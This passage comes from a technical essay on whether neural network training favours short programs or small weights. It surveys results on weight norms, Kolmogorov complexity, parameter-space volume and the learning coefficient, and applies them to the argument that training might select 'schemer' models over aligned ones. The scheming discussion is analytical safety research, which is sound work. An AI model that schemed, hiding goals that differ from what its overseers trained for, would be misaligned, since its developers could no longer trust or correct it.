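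Degree and description length still disagree when the functions being compared must fit the same data. Suppose 20 random inputs are labelled by their parity. The inputs are almost always linearly independent, so some weighted sum of the input's coordinates matches every label exactly. A learner that minimises degree will choose a linear fit, while one that minimises description length will choose parity or another function with an equally short description.

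The first learner recovers parity only if its training data include all 1,048,576 possible inputs. If one is missing, a function of degree 19 fits all the others and outputs 1,048,575 or −1,048,575 on the missing input.

Real networks are less extreme. Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary multi-layer network to compute the parity of 30 variables, each $1$ or $-1$, which have about a billion possible combinations. It failed even with 100,000 examples in random order. It succeeded with 100,000 or fewer when they first showed it only combinations with at most one $-1$, then at most two, and so on up to 30.

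## The case that small weights mean short programs or small circuits

Parity is one of the most complex functions by degree and sensitivity, even though a very short program computes it. A short program can repeat its steps any number of times, while most of the networks in the theorems about these measures run for a fixed number of steps. If a network can also repeat its steps, a few small weights may let it do what a short program does. Two recent theorems make this idea precise, one for programs and one for circuits. They are the best support so far for the claim that a preference for small weights is a preference for short descriptions.

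### Looped transformers and program length

Tiberiu Musat of ETH Zurich proved the link between small weights and short programs in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The proof is for *looped* transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. After each pass, the network's context (the row of positions it works on) grows by one position, so the network never runs out of memory and can run any program. The weights have *constant precision*, meaning each is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, such as 0.1, up to some maximum.

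For any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input, the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

$$\min_{\theta\text{ computes }f} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

$\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$. When $p = 2$, it is the sum of squares. Dividing by $\delta^p$ makes a weight of size $\delta$ count as 1. $K(f)$ is the description length of $f$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. If the formula were exact, a function whose shortest program has a million bits would need a sum of about 50,000 after dividing by $\delta^p$.

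To show that small weights imply a short program, Musat writes the network as a list of its nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the total, so a network with a small total has few of them. If it has 1,000, at most about 1,000 neurons receive input, and the rest can be deleted. Identifying the neuron at one end of a connection then takes about 10 bits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If the list is sorted by the neuron at the other end, that end and the size of the weight add a few more bits. For $k$ nonzero weights, the list takes about $k\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant multiple of $k$, and a program of fixed length can read the list and simulate the network.

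In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights with exactly 1,000 nonzero entries has about $2^{11{,}400}$ possible patterns, so choosing one stores about 11,400 bits. That is more than 11 bits per nonzero weight, even if all the nonzero weights have the same value. A second part of the network steps through the grid, reads one entry on each pass and copies the program into the context. A third part, the same for every program, then runs it. To leading order, each nonzero weight stores as many bits as it takes to list that weight, so the two bounds converge as programs get longer.

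Musat also shows that if weight decay is added to the loss as a penalty of the right strength, the weights that minimise the total compress the training data about as well as the best possible program does. The right strength depends only on the logarithm of the best compressed length, so a rough estimate of that length is enough. If the length is $10^{12}$ bits, the penalty for a weight of size $\delta$ should equal about 40 bits of training loss. The function with the lowest total may still not be the one with the shortest description.

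### Why the weights need a smallest size

The proof breaks down if nonzero weights can be arbitrarily small. Musat's network emits a symbol whenever a certain score is positive, so halving the weights behind that score lowers the norm without changing the output. If weights could also have unlimited digits, those of a single weight below 1 could encode an entire program.

Constant precision rules out both tricks. The way to store a long program with the smallest norm is then to use weights of size $\delta$ almost everywhere, which makes the norm roughly a count of the nonzero weights. The theorem therefore has the same leading term for the sum of absolute values as for the sum of squares, although these norms led to different rules in the two-input example with three optimisers. The argument requires finite $p$, because the $L_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest weight, and a network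 can add any number of smaller weights without increasing the norm. It therefore doesn't cover Xie and Li's theorem about AdamW, which uses the $L_\infty$ norm.

Real hardware also stores weights with limited precision, as Musat points out, but developers usually train with floating-point numbers, which get closer together near zero. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the smallest positive numbers are around $10^{-38}$ or below. A nonzero weight can therefore add almost nothing to the norm, so a small norm no longer implies that few weights are nonzero. The theorem is a much better fit for networks with coarsely rounded weights, such as existing language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

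### Residual networks and circuit size

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proved a related result for networks that don't loop. Jacot compares ReLU networks with skip connections (residual networks, or ResNets) to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Since a circuit can't compute a real-valued function exactly, Jacot counts the gates needed to get within an error of $\varepsilon$.

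Jacot's measure of a network's complexity is easiest to understand in a simplified form:

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \cdot \|\partial_{\theta_i} f_\theta\|.$$

To compute the complexity $R_{\text{lin}}$, we multiply each weight's size by its influence, which is how much the output typically changes per unit change in that weight. Suppose we delete most of the weights at random, with a better chance of keeping those whose product is large, and scale up the rest to compensate. About $R_{\text{lin}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ connections are then enough to keep the typical error near $\varepsilon$. With a complexity of 10 and an error of 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the original network had a million weights or a trillion. This calculation ignores some of the error, so for the proof Jacot uses a stricter measure, $R$, which also limits how much later layers can amplify errors.

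A pruned network is easy to turn into a circuit. To turn a circuit into a network, Jacot replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, each of which needs only a few ReLU units. It is harder to feed a real number into a circuit that takes binary digits, because a tiny change in the number can flip many digits at once. Jacot therefore runs the circuit at nearby grid points and blends the results.

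The two translations don't quite undo each other. Roughly speaking, and for functions that are smooth enough, a circuit with $s$ gates gives a network with a complexity of about $\varepsilon s$. Pruning that network gives a circuit of about

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{(\varepsilon s)^2}{\varepsilon^2} = s^2$$

gates. Minimising $R$ therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest one, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the smallest circuit has a million gates, the guarantee is a trillion.

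Smoothness is part of the bound because $R$ also limits how abruptly the output can change. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold needs only a small circuit, but its complexity in this sense is infinite. This gives some support to Belrose and Pope's claim that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little. The support is weak for language models, because text is discrete, so a model's behaviour can change suddenly between two similar sentences without a jump of this kind.

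Jacot's complexity is also quite different from the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. In the model that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an $R_{\text{lin}}$ of 2 for inputs of typical size 1, but their sums of squares are 2 and about 100. One advantage of Jacot's measure is that it needs no minimum weight size, because shrinking one weight and growing another to compensate doesn't lower the complexity. But evidence that training keeps the ordinary norm small isn't evidence that it keeps $R$ small.

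### Short in which language?

A third result, for much simpler networks, shows how much the meaning of "small weights" depends on the architecture. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and yes-or-no inputs. These networks correspond one-to-one to formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which are lists of AND conditions joined by OR. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" becomes "($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$)". Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), shows that the length of a function's shortest DNF formula corresponds to its minimum weight norm, and that weight decay penalizes that length.

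Parity requires a very long formula in DNF. With 20 inputs, the formula has to list all 524,288 combinations with an odd number of 1s, and each entry includes all 20 inputs, for a total of about 10.5 million literals. A circuit can compute the same function with 19 XOR gates. A looped transformer can compute parity with the same few weights for inputs of any length.

So small weights can mean a short DNF formula, a small circuit or a short program, depending on what the architecture can compute with small weights. An ordinary transformer is closest to the circuit case when it produces a single word, because it has a fixed number of layers. When it writes out a chain of reasoning and its output is fed back in as input, it is more like a looped network. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures that have constant precision and can run any program.

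### Is there a reason to expect short programs anyway?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, start instead from how widely AI systems generalise, and argue that a preference for short programs is the best available explanation.

Their argument starts from the fact that many functions fit the same training data, and the data alone can't determine which to choose. Past success with similar guesses doesn't settle the choice either, because expecting that success to continue also assumes something the data don't establish. Any learner that predicts better than chance must therefore start with a bias that it didn't get from data.

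Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards programs that are short given everything the learner can already access. For example, someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole text in three words. They prove that another predictor can do much better than an ideal learner with this bias only if the predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner couldn't access. No computer can run the ideal learner, but they think the best current AI systems roughly approximate it.

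This is a good argument that some broad bias of this kind would be useful, but it doesn't show that gradient descent has it. Ebtekar and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether practical training minimises Jacot's complexity. Their definition also fits Carlsmith's view that a goal takes few extra bits to specify if the model already has the concept, just as *Hamlet* takes few bits to specify to someone who has a copy.

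Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried rewarding short programs directly. Their training objective adds up two costs in bits:

$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model $h$ under a chosen prior $\alpha$, and the second is the number needed to describe the correct answers $Y$, given the inputs $X$ and the model's predictions. Shaw and colleagues proved that with a suitable prior, a transformer with enough layers and context can get within a fixed number of bits of the smallest total that any code of this type achieves. They used a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights. Most of the weights form a fixed interpreter, and the program is stored in a sequence of trainable vectors placed before the input. The prior then makes the description length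 of a model equal to the length of its program.

The choice of prior matters a great deal because, if every weight takes the same number of bits, the description length depends on the size of the network and not on what it computes. Belrose makes this objection about circuits of fixed size. Shaw and colleagues therefore built a version that gradient descent can optimize, in which weights take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values or if their exact values don't matter. They proved that this version also comes within a fixed number of bits of the best possible total description length.

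Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity. A transformer whose weights they had set by hand had a description length of 870 bits and was right on all the test sequences, which were outside the training distribution. When they trained from random weights with the same objective, the result had a description length of 2.8 million bits. It was right on every training example but on only 60.4% of the test sequences, not much better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The short program scored better on the objective by a factor of more than 3,000, but the optimiser never found it. In a smaller network with a similar problem, they found that the weights had settled around one value instead of several, and they suspect that something like this also happened in the transformer.

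### From gradient descent to a goal

An argument from these theorems to a claim about goals also needs the results about margins and norms. The table lists the argument's steps for a network that training pushes towards small weights.

| Step | Networks with a proof | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent reaches a KKT point of the smallest-norm problem | Homogeneous networks that already fit their training data | Transformers aren't homogeneous, and AdamW's theorem concerns a different norm |
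| That KKT point has the smallest norm | Fully connected linear networks | It is false for some ReLU networks |
| The smallest norm means a short program | Looped transformers with constant precision | Floating-point weights, and networks that don't loop |
| The short program has a particular kind of goal | None | A way to compare the programs of models with different goals |

No network meets the conditions of the first three steps at once. Lyu and Li's theorem applies to weights that change smoothly, whereas Musat's weights can only change in jumps of $\delta$. Musat's transformer also attends only to the highest-scoring position. A tiny change to the scores usually doesn't change which position that is, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Linear networks satisfy the first two steps, but their smallest norm is a norm on the multipliers and is unrelated to program length.

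For looped transformers, the second step can't hold in general. Musat's theorem has a version for networks that print a fixed string, so an algorithm that always found the smallest weights would also give a good estimate of the description length of any long string. Computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can do this. Training might still find nearly the smallest weights for the functions that matter in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to think so, because it is about the global minimum, not training. Musat also found signs that the link to short programs doesn't carry over to randomly drawn weights.

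Jacot suggests that gradient descent might reduce $R$ without going through the ordinary norm. The theorem covers hard cases, where halving the error more than quadruples the size of the circuit. In these cases, the average of several functions isn't much harder to compute than the functions themselves. This is a kind of convexity, which proofs that gradient descent succeeds often depend on. No known algorithm does much better than brute force at finding the smallest circuit, so it would be remarkable if training could find it even approximately. Jacot calls the theorem a first step and leaves the proof about training to future work.

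On the last step, Musat's result has one advantage over most margin theorems, because $K(f)$ depends on what the network does on every possible input, including inputs that never appear in training. If an aligned model and a schemer would ever behave differently, they compute different functions, and the theorem applies to both. But the theorem compares the programs for everything the two models can do, and their goals may account for only a tiny part of the difference.

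### How small a difference the theorems can detect

Suppose that a capable model's shortest program has $n = 10^{12}$ bits, and that a schemer's program is 10,000 bits shorter than an aligned model's. That is the larger of the two gaps Hubinger mentioned, and 200 times Carlsmith's upper estimate for pointing to an ordinary concept. To store the program, Musat's construction uses about

$$\frac{n}{\log_2 n - 4\log_2\log_2 n}$$

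nonzero weights. For this $n$, $\log_2 n$ is about 39.9 and $4\log_2\log_2 n$ is about 21.3, so the construction needs 54 billion weights. The leading term, $n/\log_2 n$, is only 25 billion. The construction therefore uses about 2.1 times as many weights as the formula in the theorem suggests, and this factor falls to 1.01 only when the program has nearly $10^{1{,}500}$ bits.

In the leading term, 10,000 bits correspond to about 240 weights. The gap between the construction and the leading term is 29 billion weights, more than 100 million times as many. This gap excludes the part of the network that reads the stored program, which needs another 7 billion nonzero weights, most of them of size 1. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a weight of size 1 adds 100 times as much to the sum of squares as a weight of size $\delta$, so the part that reads the program adds over ten times as much as the program itself.

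Jacot's bound is looser still. Ignoring constants, a function whose smallest circuit has $s$ gates can have a complexity anywhere between about $\varepsilon\sqrt{s}$ and $\varepsilon s$. If one function needs a trillion gates, the theorem guarantees that another has a higher complexity only if it needs more than $10^{24}$. Jacot gives a better bound for functions built from smooth steps with few inputs each. If every step has 30 inputs, the threshold is about $s^{1.1}$ gates instead of $s^2$. For a trillion-gate function, that is about 16 trillion gates, which is still far too coarse to detect a difference of 10,000 gates.

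Shaw and colleagues' result is the most precise of the three, because its error is a fixed number of bits that doesn't grow with the program. But they don't calculate that number, and it could easily be larger than the difference in complexity between two goals. The result also applies to a special objective, not to the losses developers normally use.

Small differences may still have an effect despite these errors. If the aligned model and the schemer had the same world model and planner, and stored their goals separately from both, one could swap the goals without changing anything else. Most of the error would then cancel, and the shorter goal might well allow a slightly smaller norm. But this again assumes that a network keeps its goal apart from the machinery that pursues it, an assumption Belrose and Pope reject. The shorter goal would also save around 240 weights out of at least 25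 billion, so training could end at either model unless it gets within about one part in 100 million of the smallest possible norm.

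## The case that simple functions fill more of the weight space

Training could favour short programs just because more settings of the weights compute simple functions, even if it doesn't find the smallest weights. Belrose and Hubinger came close to this idea when Belrose proposed counting with the distribution from which designers draw the starting weights.

The purest version treats training as a lottery. Draw every weight at random, keep the network if it fits the training data, and otherwise throw it away and draw again. This would take far too long in practice, but the probabilities are easy to write down. Let $P(f)$ be the parameter volume of a function $f$, and let $P(S)$ be the probability that random weights fit the training set $S$. A function that fits then wins the lottery with probability

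$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Statisticians call $P(f)$ the prior and $P(f \mid S)$ the posterior, and a learner that works this way is *Bayesian*. The data rule out some functions but don't change the odds between the rest. If random weights compute one function a thousand times as often as another, and both fit the data, the first is still a thousand times as likely after training. A schemer and an aligned model both fit, so on this view the architecture and the weight distribution determine the odds between them before training starts.

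### A ceiling but no floor

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the rule that turns a list of weights into a function. They call it the *parameter-function map*, and they argue that for neural networks it obeys the bound

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable approximation to the description length of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

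Such a bound follows from a counting argument. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. A program could compute the volume of every function from the architecture and list the functions from most to least common, and ten bits would then pick out any of the first 1,000. Each of these functions therefore has a description no longer than that program plus ten bits. The program is short, because a few pages of code can specify an architecture with any number of weights, so common functions must have short descriptions.

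The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a function with a short description can still have a tiny volume, or none. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) includes an experiment on a perceptron, a linear classifier, with seven yes-or-no inputs. The perceptron's common functions are simple, as the bound requires, but no weights make it compute parity, so parity has a volume of zero despite its short program. Similarly, Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost never computes the function that outputs the first bit of a long input.

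Simple functions can't be rare in this way on a universal computer, one that can run any program. If the program is made of random bits, as in Solomonoff induction, any function with a $K$-bit program has a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) point out in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* that less powerful systems may have no short way to produce a simple output. They examined four such systems, none of them a neural network, including the folding of random RNA sequences and the shapes of random polynomial curves. All four produced many simple but rare outputs.

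Alaskandarani and Dingle also used complexity alone to guess which of two outputs was more probable. They were right 78% to 82% of the time when random inputs generated the two outputs, but only 63% to 80% of the time when they picked the two from a list of all the outputs they had seen. The bound is therefore a better guide to what a typical random draw looks like than to how common a particular simple output is, and the simplicity argument for schemers is about particular functions.

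The bound doesn't prove that networks are biased, since it would still hold if every function were equally rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the bias by experiment. They drew weights up to ten billion times for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The volumes fitted a rule in which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, the second most common has half that probability, the third has a third of it, and so on. If the rule holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, volumes range over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show only about ten of those orders.

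The common functions all had low complexity by a measure based on data compression. But volume also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean formula and with low sensitivity. In networks this small, the measures agree too often to show which one best predicts volume.

### Is training a lottery?

Real training might select functions quite differently from random sampling of weights, because it follows the slope of the loss from one random start. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, each time starting from new random weights and stopping once it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 other images and counted each of the about $10^{30}$ possible patterns of answers as one function. To estimate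 how often random sampling would produce each function, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks with random weights.

The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the results of both methods. The probabilities of individual patterns typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Stochastic gradient descent got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the simulated lottery got 1.61% wrong. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations with Adam and other optimisers, and with networks that classified pictures of clothes or film reviews. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training and that gradient descent adds smaller corrections, which depend on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

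A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits. If training matched volume this closely for whole models, a 50-bit difference in volume between an aligned model and a schemer would determine which one training produced.

But the experiment covers only patterns common enough to appear in a million runs, and Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that the match continues for rarer ones. The patterns also record answers only on images like those in training. An aligned model and a schemer would give the same answers on inputs like those in their training, so this method would count them as one function.

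### Turning the bias up and down

If large volumes for simple functions explain why networks predict well, then weakening the bias toward simple functions should make them predict worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the final version of their study of seven-input functions. They used ten-layer networks of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. When the random weights have a narrow spread, small differences between inputs tend to fade as they pass through the layers. With a wide spread, the differences grow, and the network enters what physicists call a *chaotic* regime.

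The experiments approximated description length with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when the table of a function's outputs repeats earlier patterns. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so nearly all functions are complex. In networks whose weights had a spread of 1, the volume of weight space for each function fell roughly like $2^{-K}$. The two effects cancelled, so random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any level of complexity.

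With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as common as the average function. But complex functions so outnumbered simple ones that random networks almost always computed a complex one. After training on half of the table, these networks did much worse on simple targets than networks with a spread of 1. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with a spread of 1 usually learned simpler ones.

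Mingard and colleagues predicted these results without training any networks. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance ($0.9^{64}$) of fitting 64 random examples. They multiplied the chance of fitting the examples by the share of random networks at each level of complexity, and the result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. Wider spreads also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs.

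So the bias depends on design choices, including the type of unit, because the spread of the weights hardly affected it in ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the optimiser introduces.

The strength of the bias also matters for goals. Hubinger's calculation assumes that volume falls like $2^{-K}$, which makes $2^{30}$ schemers of 70 bits each about a thousand times as probable in total as one aligned model of 50 bits. If volume fell like $2^{-1.5K}$, the odds would be even, and at $2^{-2K}$ the aligned model would be about a thousand times as probable as all the schemers combined. Nobody has measured this exponent for anything like a goal.

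### The learning coefficient

In these experiments, a network either gives a certain table of answers or it doesn't. But when the outputs are real numbers, almost no weights match a function exactly. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* therefore describes how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. The volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

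$\lambda$ depends on what the data require, not only on the number of weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $u$ and multiplies its input by $u^2$. If the correct multiplier is 1, the squared error near $u = 1$ grows like the square of the distance from 1. Cutting the allowed error ten-thousandfold then leaves a hundredth of the volume, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the correct multiplier is 0, the squared error grows like $u^4$, so the same cut leaves a tenth of the volume and $\lambda$ is 1/4.

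In *regular* models, different weights always give different functions and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Each weight then adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, so counting weights does measure complexity. Neural networks aren't regular. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician, gives the example of a ReLU unit, where scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. He says the theory is interesting because different solutions have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data, and that the ReLU symmetry alone would be a boring technicality.

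Watanabe's *free energy formula* shows how $\lambda$ affects a Bayesian learner. The learner assigns each region of weight space a probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss of the best weights in the region. Suppose region A's loss is 0.001 lower than region B's, but its learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 5 higher. After 10,000 examples, A gains 10 from its better fit and loses 46 from its higher $\lambda$, so B is more probable. After 100,000 examples, A gains 100 and loses 58, so A is more probable. If the two regions fit equally well, a difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the region with the lower $\lambda$ after a million examples.

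The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends only on the loss on the training distribution, so a weight that has no effect until training is over adds nothing to it. $\lambda$ could therefore differ between a schemer and an aligned model if they compute their training behaviour in different ways, but not if they differ only in a switch that never operates during training.

The formula also describes the limit of unlimited data, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues against relying too heavily on that limit. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$ has a learning coefficient of 1/2, but for allowed errors well above $10^{-8}$ the volume shrinks as if the coefficient were 1/4.

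### Simple but not short

Murfet argued in 2024 that $\lambda$ is not the same thing as description length, using an example about programs. A universal computer reads a program from a tape, with a small chance of error each time it reads a symbol. The adjustable parameters are the symbols and their chances of error. A Bayesian learner has to find settings that reproduce the outputs of some unknown program.

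Suppose a program gives a wrong answer whenever the computer misreads a certain symbol, which happens 1% of the time. Another program runs the same calculation three times and takes a majority vote, so it is wrong only when at least two runs fail, about 0.03% of the time. More settings near this second program give nearly correct answers. Murfet proved that if a program still works after any $s$ misreadings of a binary symbol, that symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$ to the learning coefficient. That bound is 1/2 for an unprotected symbol and 1/3 for one that is safe against a single misreading. All else equal, lowering a symbol's contribution from 1/2 to 1/3 makes a region about ten times as probable after a million examples.

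Adding a majority vote makes a program slower and usually a little longer, but a Bayesian learner can still prefer that program because it is robust. The example shows that having a low learning coefficient is different from being short. The program isn't a neural network, though, and Murfet says nobody knows whether network training favours this kind of error correction.

One commenter disputed the contrast, saying that statisticians already understand Bayesian learning in typical models as a preference for short descriptions, with some caveats for neural networks. Murfet replied that this connection holds for regular models, but neural networks aren't regular.

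Volume still has a weaker connection to description length. Halving the allowed error multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying the weights that precisely takes about $\lambda$ more bits. But the number of bits needed to locate the weights may be very different from the length of the shortest program for the function.

### A bridge from volume to programs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tried to connect volume with program length directly. (AIT is algorithmic information theory, the theory of description length.) He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probability on all weights in a large box and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels. After each prediction, it learns the right answer and updates. He proved that for any setting of the weights $w^*$, the learner's total error over $N$ predictions, in bits, is at most

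$$C(w^*, \varepsilon) + N\varepsilon + \text{the total error of } w^*.$$

The first term is $-\log_2$ of the share of the box that matches $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. If $w^*$ makes no errors, $C$ is 1,000 bits and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the total loss over a million predictions is at most 2,000 bits.

Unlike the standard results of singular learning theory, this bound doesn't assume that later inputs resemble earlier ones, so it seems to cover behaviour after training. But it requires the learner to keep receiving the right answers, and it doesn't limit when the errors occur. All 2,000 bits of error could fall on the first few hundred inputs of a new kind, which is enough for 200 predictions that each give the right answer a probability of about one in a thousand.

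The bound is about volume, and Bushnaq offers only conjectures about how volume relates to programs. He thinks a learner using programs can probably predict about as well as one using networks, because a computer can simulate a network. Goal-selection arguments need a claim in the other direction, that every short program occupies a large volume of weight space. Bushnaq expects this to be false for many architectures.

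He had hoped to prove it for transformers that write out a chain of thought, since they can simulate a universal computer. The idea resembles counting the one-megabyte files that contain a given program. A shorter program leaves more of the file free to hold anything, so more files contain it. In a network, however, unused weights interfere with the calculation unless they have suitable values. Bushnaq's constructions therefore multiply the program length by a factor greater than 1. If that factor were 1.1, it would add 100 billion bits to a trillion-bit program, while two goals might differ by only 50 bits.

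An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, proposed a full equivalence between Bayesian learning on such networks and Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, time and memory. According to a note added in December 2025, the sketch contains many mistakes. In a discussion of it, Murfet argued that this approach gives only an upper limit on the learning coefficient $\lambda$. A short program guarantees a fairly low $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ may be even lower for reasons unrelated to length, such as error correction.

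Even a complete proof about volume would leave out some of what gradient descent does in real training. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, one participant objected that networks struggle to learn which of their inputs determine a parity, although simple linear algebra solves the problem. With 30 inputs there are about a billion candidates, and each random example rules out about half of those remaining. A Bayesian learner that considers all the candidates equally likely would need little more than 30 examples, while Abbe and colleagues' network failed with 100,000. The sketch itself contains the concession that Bayesian learning can solve this problem and gradient descent can't.

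### Random looped transformers

A second result in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* suggests that volume doesn't match program length in looped transformers with random weights, even though these networks can run any program and Musat's theorem ties their minimum weight norm to program length. The result applies when the weights are drawn independently from a single distribution and their number grows without limit, and it depends on the expected number of nonzero weights.

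If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit as the network grows, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value goes to zero. For example, if each weight has a 1% chance of being nonzero, a network with a billion weights has about ten million nonzero ones. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network outputs nothing, whatever its input, because a few nonzero weights scattered among billions rarely form a path from input to output.

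This doesn't rule out a preference for short programs, because a network with large weights can still compute a simple function. Musat leaves open the case with infinitely many nonzero weights and calls the negative findings partial.

A second obstacle is that if each function's probability fell exponentially with its smallest norm, the probabilities would sum to infinity. The norm grows only like $K/\log K$, so the probabilities would fall more slowly than the number of functions rises. This is an extreme version of what happened in the chaotic networks, where complex functions had more total probability than simple ones because there were so many more of them.

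The most general result is therefore the one-way bound. If random weights often compute a function, that function has a short description, given the architecture. The simplicity argument for schemers relies on the converse, that a function with a short description has a high probability, and the perceptron shows that this can fail completely. Someone who accepts the lottery picture could drop description length and compare volumes directly, by measuring how much of a real network's weight space holds schemers and how much holds aligned models, even though the two behave identically on all the training data.

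## Do trained networks find the shortest or smallest solution?

Nobody can yet measure the volumes of schemers and aligned models, but on small tasks researchers can write down an exact solution and compare its norm and description length with those of the solution training produces. They can also test whether training finds the exact solution, and whether it stays there if it starts there.

### An exact counter with enormous weights

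*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network reads a string one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. After the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest perfectly.

Lan and colleagues used an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at each letter. They set the weights by hand so that one memory cell goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, which works for strings of any length. They also trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It was right up to 72 a's and failed at 73, because it had learned to count but gradually lost some of its count along the way.

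The leak occurs because an LSTM multiplies its memory at each letter by a factor just below 1. Larger weights push that factor closer to 1. If the input used to compute the factor is 5, the factor is 0.9933, so after 73 letters only 61% of the first a's contribution is left. Lan and colleagues set many weights to 127, which makes the leak far too small to matter.

They measured description length by writing each weight as a fraction and counting the bits in the numerator and denominator. A whole number like 127 is short by this measure, while a typical trained weight isn't. The table gives the approximate lowest values they found at and around each network.

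| Measure | Exact network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2,480 | 163 |
| Sum of squared weights | 372,000 | 420 |
| Description length | 3,920 bits | 5,880 bits |

So the exact network is shorter, but its sum of squares is nearly 900 times that of the trained network. The choice of 127 exaggerates the gap. With weights a tenth as large, the exact network would still keep about 99% of the count over 3,000 letters, and its sum of squares would be about nine times that of the trained network, so the two measures would still rank the networks differently.

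Lan and colleagues compared scores and didn't train any networks with the description-length penalty. They also looked at only a two-dimensional slice of the weight space around each network, so they can't rule out another exact network with small weights.

### Starting from the right answer

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues tested whether a search that starts at an exact solution stays there. They used six artificial languages, including nested brackets, sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a network that gave every possible next symbol its true probability.

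They then ran a genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. In three versions, the score was the training loss plus a penalty on the network's description length, the sum of its absolute weights (L1) or the sum of its squared weights (L2). A fourth version had no penalty but capped the network's description length. For runs in which the search could change only the weights, the table shows how far the final loss on test strings was above the best possible loss.

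| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| One type of bracket | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
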